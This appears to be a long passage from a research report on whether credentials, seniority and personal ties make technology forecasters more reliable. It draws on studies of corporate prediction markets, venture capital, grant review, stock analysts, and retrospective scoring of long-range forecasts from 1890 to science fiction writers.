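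Junior staff earned slightly better returns than senior staff. Cowgill and colleagues found that returns rose by about 2 percentage points with each level of management between the trader and the chief executive. Length of service made no clear difference to returns, although new employees were more optimistic. Traders with more experience in the markets earned better returns, and at all three companies, traders who had done well in the past continued to do better. Participation was voluntary, with prizes totalling $10,000 a quarter, and senior managers may not have tried very hard. The 2013 analysis leaves out management level, so the finding about seniority rests on one early draft.

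It is hard to tell whether Google's optimists believed their forecasts. Some may have wanted to make their projects look healthy, because the betting prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website. But after a 2% rise in Google's share price, bets on good outcomes briefly became 3 to 4 percentage points more expensive, which looks more like a change of mood than an attempt to impress managers. New employees may also have mistaken targets for forecasts, since Google advised teams to set goals that they would meet only 65% of the time.

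Koch's markets showed almost no bias over almost five years, with 57 hand-picked employees forecasting mostly events outside the company. Google's optimism faded as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. In the published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) describe Google's optimism as the most notable flaw in markets that otherwise worked fairly well.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at different companies in which senior management had internal markets closed or restricted after the markets predicted trouble with a project. Google's leaders reacted better. Traders there had correctly expected the company to fail to hire an executive for a new project. After six quarters without a hire, a senior manager joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", and the company changed its plans and filled the position. Outsiders usually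 hear only what management decides to announce, so a confidently announced date doesn't show that the staff believe it.

### Founders who became investors

Venture capitalists' results depend partly on judging which technologies and teams will succeed. Gompers and Mukharlyamov (2022), in *Transferable Skills?*, asked whether having founded a company makes someone better at such judgments. Using American data from 1990 to mid-2019, they compared 825 investors who had founded a venture-backed company with 12,195 "professional" investors who had not. They counted an investment as a success if the company went public or sold for more than the total capital invested in it.

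| Investor's background | Investments that succeeded | Investments that went public |
|---|---|---|
| Founded a successful company | 29.8% | 12.4% |
| Had not founded a venture-backed company | 23.2% | 9.4% |
| Founded an unsuccessful company | 19.2% | 7.1% |

Successful founders thus did about 6.5 percentage points better than professional investors, and unsuccessful founders 4 points worse. About 30% of the founders had been successful, and they made more investments each than the unsuccessful ones. Gompers and Mukharlyamov do not average the two groups, but doing so gives founders as a whole a success rate of 22% or 23%, almost the same as that of professionals. Knowing that an investor has run a start-up is therefore almost no help in predicting their success unless one also knows how the start-up did.

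Even a successful founder has a modest advantage in any single comparison. If a successful founder and a professional each make one investment, both investments succeed or both fail about 61% of the time. When only one succeeds, the founder made it about 58% of the time.

Some of successful founders' advantage over professional investors comes from access to better deals. The founders more often backed people who had started companies before (14.1% of their investments, compared with 8.4% for professionals), and such people succeed more often. They also joined better investment firms, usually ones that had financed their start-ups. In the statistical analysis, comparing investors within the same firm reduced the founders' lead from 8.5 points to about 6. After also adjusting for the visible quality of the deals, the lead was 5.9 points in the industry of the founder's start-up but only 1.6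 points in other industries.

That pattern fits the earlier finding that specialists did better on trends they had published about. The founder of a successful medical device company may be worth listening to about medical devices, but that success is a weak reason to trust their forecast about batteries.

Gompers and Mukharlyamov also tried to separate choosing good companies from helping them afterwards. Investors more often back entrepreneurs who resemble them, so the researchers used shared schooling, ethnicity and gender to estimate how likely each entrepreneur was to get money from an investor who had been a successful founder, regardless of the quality of the business. Entrepreneurs with a higher estimated chance did better. When the researchers repeated the test for other investors with excellent recent records, the advantage disappeared. They conclude that investors who had been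 successful founders improve the companies they back, while the other top investors mainly get or choose better deals.

The method assumes resemblance affects a company's success only by changing who invests in it. That may be wrong if, for example, people from the same university also work together better. The estimated benefit was about four times the ordinary difference of 7 points, which seems too large to take literally. The researchers suggest some of the benefit may be a halo effect, in which customers, employees and later investors trust a start-up because a famous founder has backed it.

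If the halo effect is real, an investor's reputation can help make a prediction come true without any special foresight. Useful advice and introductions can do the same. Either would be a good reason for a start-up to want money from a founder who invests, but not for anyone else to believe that founder's forecast about a technology he or she can't influence.

### Four public forecasts

Executives' best-known forecasts are usually about their own products, so they often have some control over the outcome. In January 2007 Steve Jobs of Apple announced the iPhone and set a goal of "1% market share" in 2008, or about 10 million phones. Apple sold about 13.7 million that year. Jobs deserves credit for a forecast that many in the industry doubted, but Apple also cut the price sharply in July 2008, which no outside forecaster could have done.

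In March 2017, Elon Musk of Tesla forecast how quickly the company could deliver a giant battery to South Australia, offering to have it "installed and working 100 days from contract signature or it is free". The battery began operating 63 days after the signing from which the 100 days were counted. Tesla had already built about half of it when that contract was signed, so the deadline was easier to meet than it sounded. Still, Musk knew the state of the technology and had a strong financial reason not to promise too much.

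Two years later he told investors that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020. At the end of that year it had none. It had only a test version of its self-driving software, which a selected group of drivers had to supervise. Tesla's first robotaxi rides for the public began in June 2025, in a small part of Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat. His success at building a battery from proven parts was no guide to whether he could solve an open research problem.

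Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. He later said that the 90% forecast had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. It was wrong for the software industry as a whole, since even Google said in October 2025 that AI was writing only about half of its code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI's share of the code therefore grew as Amodei predicted, but more slowly, unless he meant only the code at Anthropic and some of its customers.

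### Inside knowledge and the wish to impress

An executive may know from private tests that a product is nearly ready, but may also gain from announcing an early date, which can attract investors and engineers and discourage competitors. Less than two weeks after Musk's robotaxi forecast, Tesla raised more than $2 billion. That doesn't show that Musk disbelieved his forecast, and an optimist with no shares to sell might have made the same one.

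The surveys and markets suggest that forecasts would still be wrong without the incentive. The finance chiefs in Duke's survey did not have to give their names and had no investors to impress, yet they were badly overconfident. Some of the optimism in Google's markets also seems to have been sincere. People who discount a forecast only when they suspect a sales pitch will therefore discount too little.

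Readers can learn more by comparing forecasts that differ in what the forecaster stands to gain. If an executive forecasts suppliers' products accurately but regularly predicts the company's own products too early, a lack of technical understanding is probably not the reason. A forecast is also better evidence of what the forecaster believes if customers get a refund when it proves wrong.

The evidence above doesn't show how often executives are right. Two of the four forecasts were clear successes, but the selection deliberately includes both successes and failures. Even in a random sample, two successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

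Adding more famous examples would not solve the problem. Suppose executives make 1,000 forecasts and 600 come true. If journalists repeat 2% of the correct ones and 10% of the embarrassing ones, the public will remember 12 successes and 40 failures and conclude that executives are wrong 77% of the time instead of 40%. An admirer's selection would overstate executives' accuracy. Both selections would also leave out most executives whose companies failed, since people still quote Microsoft's early leaders but seldom their bankrupt competitors.

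A fair count would need a complete list, such as every product date that a group of companies gave investors over ten years. The count would also show whether executives with the longest careers or the highest posts missed their dates by less than others did.

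## What investors and reviewers gain and lose from knowing people

Investors and grant reviewers often judge people they know, and years later we can see which companies and research projects succeeded. Their judgments therefore allow an indirect test of acquaintance as a credibility signal. None of the studies below tests it directly by asking people how much they trust various technology forecasters, some of whom they know personally, and then scoring those forecasters' predictions. The study in which life scientists rated each other came close, but they were predicting each other's performance on factual questions.

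Investments are an imperfect substitute for forecasts. An investor presumably expects a company to do well, but may then join its board and help choose its managers. As with founders who became investors, a personal connection can therefore change how the company does without making anyone better at predicting it.

### Investors who team up with people like themselves

Venture capitalists often share deals, with one finding a company and an investor from another firm joining later. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012) studied 3,510 venture capitalists who invested in 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. The sample included 17,473 pairs of people investing together for the first time. The researchers counted an investment as a success only if the company went public.

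The researchers divided similarities between partners into ability and affinity. They measured ability by whether someone had a degree from one of 17 leading American universities. Affinity meant having the same gender, school or former employer, or belonging to the same ethnic minority, which they mostly inferred from surnames. They justified this division by showing that a top degree raised an individual investor's chance of success by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 17.7%, while ethnicity and gender made no consistent difference.

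Gompers and colleagues compared the actual pairs of investors with 50,000 that could have formed but did not, to find out which partners investors preferred. The alternative partner had usually invested in the same industry within 30 days of the real deal. The table shows how each similarity changed the chances that two people would invest together and that their company would go public. The changes are relative, so a 10% increase would raise a 20% chance to 22%.

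| What the two investors share | Chance of investing together | Chance that the company goes public |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees from top universities | 8.5% higher | About 11% higher than with one such degree |
| Undergraduate college | 42.5% higher | 22% lower |
| Ethnic minority group | 22.8% higher | 25% lower |
| Former employer | 64% higher | 18% lower |

Investors were most drawn to the kinds of partner with whom they did worse. On average, 21% of the pairs' investments succeeded, but having attended the same college reduced this to about 16%. If a pair from the same college and an average pair each make one investment and only one succeeds, the successful investment will be the average pair's about 58% of the time.

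It is less clear that friendship was the cause. Gompers and colleagues suggest that people from the same college are especially likely to know each other, but their data don't show whether any two investors had met. Attending the same business school had no effect on success, although people make friends there too.

They illustrate the pattern with "Mr. A", an MIT graduate who had lived in Israel and who shared 14 deals with other investors. In nine of the deals, his partners had top degrees but a different ethnic background, and in the other five they were Jewish. Four of the companies went public, all of them among the nine. The example is less striking than it looks, because chance alone would put all four successes among those nine deals about one time in eight.

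The data also allow a rare comparison between a credential and a track record. On the next deal, an investor whose earlier deals had all succeeded had about an 8-point higher chance of success than one whose earlier deals had all failed. A top degree therefore went with about the same increase as a 30-point higher past success rate. But the investors averaged only seven or eight deals each, so many of their records probably reflected luck more than skill. The degree may also have helped its holders get into better deals. When the researchers tried to adjust for this among pairs of investors, the benefit of top degrees was no longer statistically significant.

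### Poor choices or poor management?

Investors may accept a weaker company because they enjoy working with a friend, or because a friend can persuade them more easily. Either would be a failure of forecasting. Or they may choose equally good companies but run them badly, perhaps because friends on a board are reluctant to disagree, which would be evidence about boards more than about forecasts.

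Gompers and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing companies that looked equally promising at the time of investment. They adjusted for stage of development, financing round, press coverage and whether a founder had started a venture-backed company before. These adjustments reduced the estimated harm from affinity by only 17%, from 0.237 to 0.197 on their scale. They attribute the other 83% mainly to what the investors did after investing.

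Two further tests supported the same conclusion. Affinity did the most harm among companies that had looked better than the median, which is hard to explain if friends simply chose weak ones. The researchers also estimated each pair's affinity from how similar their colleagues were, leaving out everyone who worked on the deal, and found that pairs from firms with similar staff also did worse. *The cost of friendship* (2016), the published version, adds that the harm was greatest in early-stage investments and again attributes it to poor decisions after the investment.

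The 83% figure is less certain than it sounds, because it is the share of the harm left over after adjusting for a few visible characteristics. That adjustment leaves out what investors learn from seeing the product, meeting the founders and reading the contracts. If the visible characteristics captured only half of the relevant difference in quality, poor selection would account for about a third of the harm instead of a sixth. A promising company's chance of success can also drop further than a weak one's. And firms with similar staff may hear about the same deals, so the colleagues' similarity could affect success in other ways.

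If Gompers and colleagues are right about the cause, their results are weak evidence that friends make worse forecasts. Managing a company involves predictions, such as whether a new chief executive will do well, but the researchers could observe only whom investors chose as partners, not how they made those management decisions. Investors strongly preferred former colleagues, whose work they may have seen at first hand, and then did worse with them than with others. If they chose these partners because they expected better results, their trust was misplaced, but they may have chosen them simply because they enjoyed their company.

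### Partners who work together often

Shared backgrounds are only a rough measure of acquaintance, but *Getting tired of your friends* (Du and Hellmann, 2024) studies investors who have actually worked together. It examines deals from 1990 to 2012 involving 100 of the most active US venture capital firms and follows the companies until 2020. It compares each pair of firms with itself at other times. Otherwise, close relationships could look more useful than they are, because two excellent firms may both succeed often and work together often.

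The more financing rounds two firms had recently shared, the worse their next joint investment did. Each additional round over the previous five years, not counting rounds in the same company, reduced that company's chance of going public by 0.55 percentage points and its chance of any successful exit, which includes a profitable sale, by 0.82 points. A fairly large increase of 3.7 shared rounds reduced these chances by about 2 and 3 points, from averages of 30% and 62%. Deals from the previous two years accounted for most of the effect.

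Du and Hellmann argue that firms lose opportunities to learn from others when they keep working with the same partner. They find that firms eventually pull back from very close relationships, but more slowly than performance declines. A boom in one industry could produce a similar pattern if two firms did many deals together during the boom and their later ones failed. The researchers adjusted for year and industry separately, which would not fully remove the effect of a boom limited to one industry. Their data also track firms rather than individuals, and the people who built a relationship may have left.

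A 2016 study by Bottazzi and colleagues comes closer to measuring trust itself. It found that higher "generalized trust" between venture capital firms was associated with lower investment performance. Generalized trust is trust in a broad group of people, though, and someone can distrust a group while trusting a particular member of it.

### Investors who share a university with the founder

Knowing the founder seems to have the opposite effect. In *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing*, Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found that about one in three American venture capital deals between 2000 and 2020 involved a founder and an investor from the same university. To test whether this was a coincidence, they compared each investment with similar ones that the investor could have made. For example, in 2010 True Ventures led an early investment in Duo Security, a Michigan technology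 company. The alternatives were GamerSaloon and Local Orbit, two other Michigan technology companies raising their first money that year.

An investor had about a 2% chance of choosing any particular company in these comparisons. Having attended the same university as the founder raised that chance by 0.22 percentage points, or about a tenth. The effect nearly doubled when the two had attended at the same time, and it was stronger for founders from less selective universities, because investors could infer less from their degrees. Investors also put about 18% more money into companies whose founders shared their university.

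To separate personal ties from other reasons a firm might favour certain universities, Garfinkel and colleagues studied what happened when a partner left. The firm's yearly chance of backing a founder from that partner's university fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 68% of the average, compared with similar firms. The fall was 3.7 points when the partner had died, retired or left the industry, so competition from the partner's new venture capital firm can't explain it. Investment in a new partner's university rose after the hire, but the rise had begun beforehand, which makes that result harder to interpret.

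Among companies funded by 2016, those whose founders attended the same university as the investor were 2.7 percentage points more likely to go public than others in the same investor's portfolio. The average rate was 7.4%. If a third of the investments were connected in this way, roughly 9.2% of connected companies and 6.5% of the others went public. One connected and one unconnected company would then have the same outcome about 85% of the time. When only one went public, it would be the connected one about 59% of the time, so the advantage is modest in any single comparison.

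Garfinkel and colleagues attribute the advantage to choosing better companies rather than helping them more. If help were the reason, companies should do worse after the partner from the founder's university leaves, but the researchers found no significant decline. This explanation makes the results more relevant to forecasting than those on pairs of investors.

However, connected companies received larger investments, which may have helped them succeed and so explain part of the advantage. The researchers don't list investment size among their adjustments. A partner's later departure would not reveal the effect of the money, because the company would already have it.

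It is also uncertain how much personal acquaintance contributed. Having been at university together made investors more willing to back a founder but did not significantly improve the company's chance of going public. It should have improved that chance if investors were using what they had learned from knowing founders as students. They may instead have asked former teachers or mutual friends about founders they had never met.

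### Knowing the founder and knowing another investor

Garfinkel and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those for pairs of investors because a shared ethnicity offers comfort, while a shared university offers common experience and knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gompers and colleagues found that pairs of investors also did worse when they had attended the same college.

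The value of a personal tie probably depends more on whom it connects. An investor who went to university with the founder of a battery start-up may know that the founder exaggerates, or finishes projects that others abandon, which is useful when judging the founder's claims. If the investor then consults a friend from the same university, the friend may have heard the same stories and may be reluctant to disagree. A friend who makes the same mistakes as the investor adds little, whereas a battery chemist who has never met either of them may notice a problem that both missed.

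Knowing the founder seems to help when investors choose a company, while similarity between investors seems to do most of its harm afterwards, so both effects could occur in the same deal. The two studies used different databases and mostly covered different decades, so a better test would measure both ties in the same set of investments.

### Grant reviewers close to an applicant's work

Investors may show favouritism even if their connected investments do better on average. Someone who knows fellow alumni well could choose excellent companies among them and also back a few weak ones out of loyalty. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated reviewers' knowledge from their favouritism in funding decisions by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Li found that reviewers were both better informed about work in their own area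 and more biased towards it.

Li called an applicant and a reviewer related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a citation shows that their research was close, though they might never have met. Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes a dataset of almost 100,000 applications. Li measured their quality by citations to publications on the proposed work. Even rejected applications could be measured this way, because the NIH expects such strong preliminary results that researchers often apply when the work is nearly complete. Li counted only articles that appeared too soon for the grant itself to have affected them.

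Good researchers are more likely to have been cited by reviewers, so comparing applicants whom reviewers have cited with those they haven't would be misleading. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers at a meeting, but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, and two temporary members another. The appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that applicants in such comparisons were of statistically similar quality.

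Bias towards a field should raise the chances of all its applicants, whereas better information should help the strong ones and hurt the weak ones. The draft reports both effects. Each additional permanent member close to an applicant's work raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also much better at identifying high-quality applications when a permanent member worked in the same area.

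Li uses a simple model to show why a committee might still listen to a biased reviewer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the quality of applications is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the committee can always spend the money on something worth 60. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area sees the exact quality but counts funding the area as worth an extra 20 points. The reviewer therefore recommends everything above 40. A third of the recommended applications are worse than the alternative, but their average quality is 70, so the committee should accept the advice.

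The committee gains an average of 6 points per application by following the biased reviewer's recommendations, compared with always choosing the alternative. It would gain 4 points with an impartial reviewer who can judge only half of the applications and rejects the rest. If the first reviewer's bias rises to 30 points, the gain falls to 3.5 and the impartial reviewer becomes the better choice. If the bias exceeds 40 points, the recommended applications are on average worse than the alternative, and the committee should ignore the biased reviewer.

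At the NIH, the benefit of better information seems to have slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Li estimates that excluding closely related reviewers would reduce the average quality of funded projects by around 3%, according to *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (American Economic Association, 2017), a summary of the published paper. This estimate depends on citations being a good measure of quality. The reviewers were also often judging nearly finished research, which is easier than predicting what a technology will do in 20 years.

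Reviewers may be harsher on applicants in their own area because they see them as competitors. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) mentions a blinded experiment in which reviewers whose work was closer to the applicant's were harsher. So when an expert praises or dismisses a colleague's forecast, listeners can't assume which way the expert is biased.

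### Analysts who went to school with managers

Personal ties may help stock analysts make better recommendations. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell‐Side School Ties*, found that analysts' recommendations earned up to 6.6% a year more when the analysts had attended the same institution as a company's senior managers than when they had not.

The advantage largely depended on what managers were allowed to tell people privately. In 2000 the United States adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stops listed companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before the public. Recommendations with a school tie earned 9.36% a year more than others before the rule, and the difference was nearly zero afterwards. The end of the dot-com boom and other changes in 2000 might also explain the drop, but Cohen and colleagues found a large advantage throughout the period in the United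 Kingdom, where the rules on selective disclosure did not change.

The analysts' ties thus seem to have helped them get information more than understand the managers' characters. If going to school with managers had helped analysts judge whether they were honest or competent, some of the advantage should have survived the rule. The ties don't seem to have done much harm either, since analysts who were too generous to old schoolmates would have done worse than others once the private information stopped.

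Regulation Fair Disclosure doesn't cover private start-ups, so investors who know founders can still learn things that others can't. Someone with friends at a battery company may likewise hear that its new cells keep failing in tests. Until the company announces the problem, that person can better forecast when the product will go on sale. The tip helps much less in forecasting battery prices in 2040, which depend on many other companies and on research that nobody has done yet.

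## Old technology forecasts scored against what happened

People have published long-range predictions about technology for well over a century, and researchers have checked several large collections of them to count how many came true. These predictions are more relevant to this report than election forecasts or guesses about experiments, because they concern technology and often look decades ahead. However, the forecasters chose what to predict, so someone with a poor score may have attempted harder questions.

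### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

The oldest of these collections, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), has the most direct evidence on expertise. It compared Americans' predictions from those years about new technology and its effects with what had happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific field being forecast. An electrical engineer's predictions about electric power, for example, would have deserved no more trust than a chemical engineer's. Wise concluded that one expert, or non-expert, appeared to be as good a predictor as another.

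This seems to conflict with the tournaments in which social scientists who had published on a topic forecast it better. Those forecasts covered no more than a year, and knowing where a field stands today may matter less over 40 years. However, Tetlock's nuclear specialists kept their lead for 25 years, so the advantage of expertise doesn't always fade over long periods.

Because predictions that survive in print tend to come from writers, journalists and others who followed the subject, Wise's non-experts were probably better informed than typical members of the public. If so, Wise's result resembles Tetlock's finding that well-informed outsiders did about as well as specialists, and it doesn't show that experts forecast no better than uninformed people.

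Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. An engineer who correctly foresees a cheap electric lorry may be wrong about what it will do to railways or small towns. Predictions of no change were no more or less accurate than predictions of change. Tetlock's hedgehogs lost points by expecting too much change, but expecting none is apparently no more accurate over several decades of technological progress.

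The subject of a prediction seems to have mattered more than who made it. Wise sorted the forecasts into 18 areas of technology, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* in the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*. Only 18% of 22 forecasts about housing were right, compared with 78% of 18 forecasts about new materials. The median area scored 45%, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. With so few forecasts in each area, luck must have exaggerated the gap between housing and materials, but luck alone would rarely produce one so large.

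The textbook's claim that these results are "much better than chance" is hard to justify. An open-ended prediction about how people will build houses has no chance rate to compare against, unlike a coin toss, where the rate is 50%. Whether getting 45% right is impressive or poor depends on how obvious the predictions were.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had unusually strong credentials as a leading nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation with dozens of staff. The book drew on five years of the institute's work.

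Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least as good as "Okay", the second-best grade.

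The highest-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The lowest-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The judges disagreed most about vague items, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

How bad the 45% result is depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90% to 95% of the list to come true. He points to the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they should have considered the innovations on the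 main list more likely than that.

On this reading, they were extremely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 occurred, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which a great likelihood meant between 65% and 90%. At 70%, the score would still be 0.31.

We can't tell from Kahn's list whether his standing made him a better or worse forecaster than his contemporaries, because, as Muehlhauser notes, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 innovations.

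### When a field passes for a forecaster's skill

Albright also divided the list into nine fields, including aerospace, defence, materials, and health. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields. With the same institute and methods, the two authors would have looked like excellent forecasters if they had written only about computers and communication.

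Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication already showed sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost. Someone could be right about computers in 2000 by extending those trends, without unusual insight, but forecasters of human hibernation had no comparable trend to extend.

Comparing forecasters from different fields can therefore give the wrong answer about who forecasts better. In the invented example below, two people each make 100 forecasts, mostly about their own field.

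| Forecaster | Computing forecasts right | Other forecasts right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 60 of 80 (75%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 67% |
| Transport engineer | 17 of 20 (85%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 53% |

The transport engineer forecasts better on both kinds of question but has the worse overall record, because most of the engineer's forecasts are about harder subjects. A listener who saw only the totals would prefer the computer scientist, and might then trust them about transport.

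Microsoft's early leaders, such as Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold, foresaw much of what people would later do with computers. Their deep knowledge of the technology may explain this, as people who favor insiders often argue. But they were forecasting in an unusually predictable field, often gave no dates, and, like other executives, could influence the outcome. Anyone who picks them from memory also leaves out people who knew just as much and were wrong.

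### Method and time horizon

A larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

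The forecasters' credentials were not among the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists the attributes as forecasting method, time horizon, area of technology, type of prediction, the technology's maturity and complexity, where the forecast came from, which region it concerned, and the type of publication. The study is therefore not evidence that degrees or seniority make no difference.

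These evaluations compared types of publication, which is the closest they came to testing credentials. Forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as others, though readers may trust a government report more than a magazine article because it carries official authority. The government forecasts also needed more interpretation before anyone could grade them.

The study also compared forecasting methods. Expert-based methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. Fye and colleagues infer that expert-based methods are best for predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods for predicting when.

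*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, explains that they counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event took place between 1997 and 2003. If an expert predicted in 2000 that a certain kind of electric lorry would be on sale in 2010, and it appeared in 2016, the forecast would fail because of its date, even though the expert was right that the lorry would go on sale.

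The rule allows a larger error for longer forecasts. A one-year forecast has to be correct to within about four months, while a 30-year forecast can miss by nine years. Even so, only 14% of forecasts for more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with about 38% of those for ten years or less.

The finding about experts fits the battery chemist who judges materials well but not dates, and it suggests taking the date from a cost curve instead. But the forecasts addressed different questions. Experts may have predicted events that were almost certain to happen eventually, and analysts may have used numbers mainly for technologies that were already improving steadily. The study also didn't separate eminent experts from obscure ones, so it doesn't help in choosing between two chemists.

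The research team later extended the work to 1,055 forecasts. According to New Space Economy, accuracy again varied with method and time horizon, but the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed. Accuracy seemed to depend on luck or on unrecorded attributes. Credentials could be one of those attributes, though nothing in the data suggests it.

Mullins's follow-up looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, and included subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. Among the 423 forecasts, those based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, whether or not the analysis used numbers. Within this group, how far ahead a forecast looked no longer affected its accuracy. Again, none of the six attributes Mullins recorded described the forecaster.

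Adding forecasters' credentials to this kind of database would be difficult because several of the 16 documents in Mullins's study came from the United Nations or NASA, where no single person is responsible for a prediction. A researcher could code the institution's prestige instead, but when an institution employs hundreds of people, its prestige is weak evidence about any one of them.

Both studies also report that forecasts generally beat an uninformed guess. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the follow-up for Open Philanthropy, is not convinced by the studies' models of guessing. He adds that the sponsors of even the best-known long-range forecasts apparently never checked them. Forecasters could therefore gain a reputation from publishing a forecast, decades before anyone scored it.

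### Military technology in 2020

Long-range forecasts of military technology have the most favourable score. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, extracted 81 statements about technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources. Ten senior US Army scientists, all with doctorates, rated the statements from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

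That is a long way from 14%, and much of the difference probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use, no matter how early. For example, if a 1996 forecast said that an armed drone of a certain type would exist in 2020, and the drone was flying by 2005, they would count the forecast as a success. Under the 30% rule, the same forecast would fail because the drone did not first appear between about 2013 and 2027.

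They also calculated two other scores from the same judgments and their own review of the list. By these scores, 81% of the forecasts were at least half true, and 89% at least pointed towards research that is still active and promising. The last standard is weak, since armies can spend decades on promising research that never produces a usable weapon.

Kott and Perconti made two other choices whose effects on the result are hard to measure. They left out vague statements and removed caveats, so that "it is possible, if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. They also did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, so a forecaster who named only obvious weapons and missed the most important one could still get a perfect score. They acknowledge this omission as a serious limitation.

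Accuracy varied by field here too. Forecasts about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons for targets in direct view scored only 0.50. Albright had found a similar gap over a different period and with civilian as well as military technologies, so the gap is unlikely to be peculiar to one list of forecasts.

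The five sources were a news magazine's compilation, a think tank's report, a book by the Brookings Institution scholar Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of a project run by army officers, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, who was an army intelligence officer when he wrote it. Comparing their accuracy would have helped test whether credentials matter, but Kott and Perconti decided against it because they considered it unfair to grade a novel as a forecast, or to grade O'Hanlon after stripping out his discussions of uncertainty.

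A comparison might not have revealed much anyway, because the novel supplied only 12 statements and O'Hanlon's book 33. With average accuracy at about 0.76, the two would have to differ by nearly 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Kott and Perconti call some of the novel's predictions uncannily accurate and suggest that Peters's job may be the reason. That is plausible, but one novelist's record can't show that intelligence officers forecast better than other novelists.

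Some of the forecasts may also have helped bring about what they predicted. Kott and Perconti worked for the army's research laboratory and argue that such forecasts are useful in deciding what research to fund. If planners in the 1990s read that unmanned scouts were coming and paid for their development, the forecasters' standing would have made the forecasts more accurate by influencing what was built, as with successful founders who invest in start-ups.

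### Three science fiction writers

Some futurists are famous because a prediction came true, which can bias any test of famous futurists. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this by choosing people who were famous for other reasons. He asked the research group Arb to score the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction.

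Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and scored the predictions it found about events at least 30 years away. It also rated how difficult each prediction would have been to make at the time. The percentages below exclude predictions that Arb judged ambiguous.

| Writer | All predictions right | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
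| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but expected robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were that something probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen.

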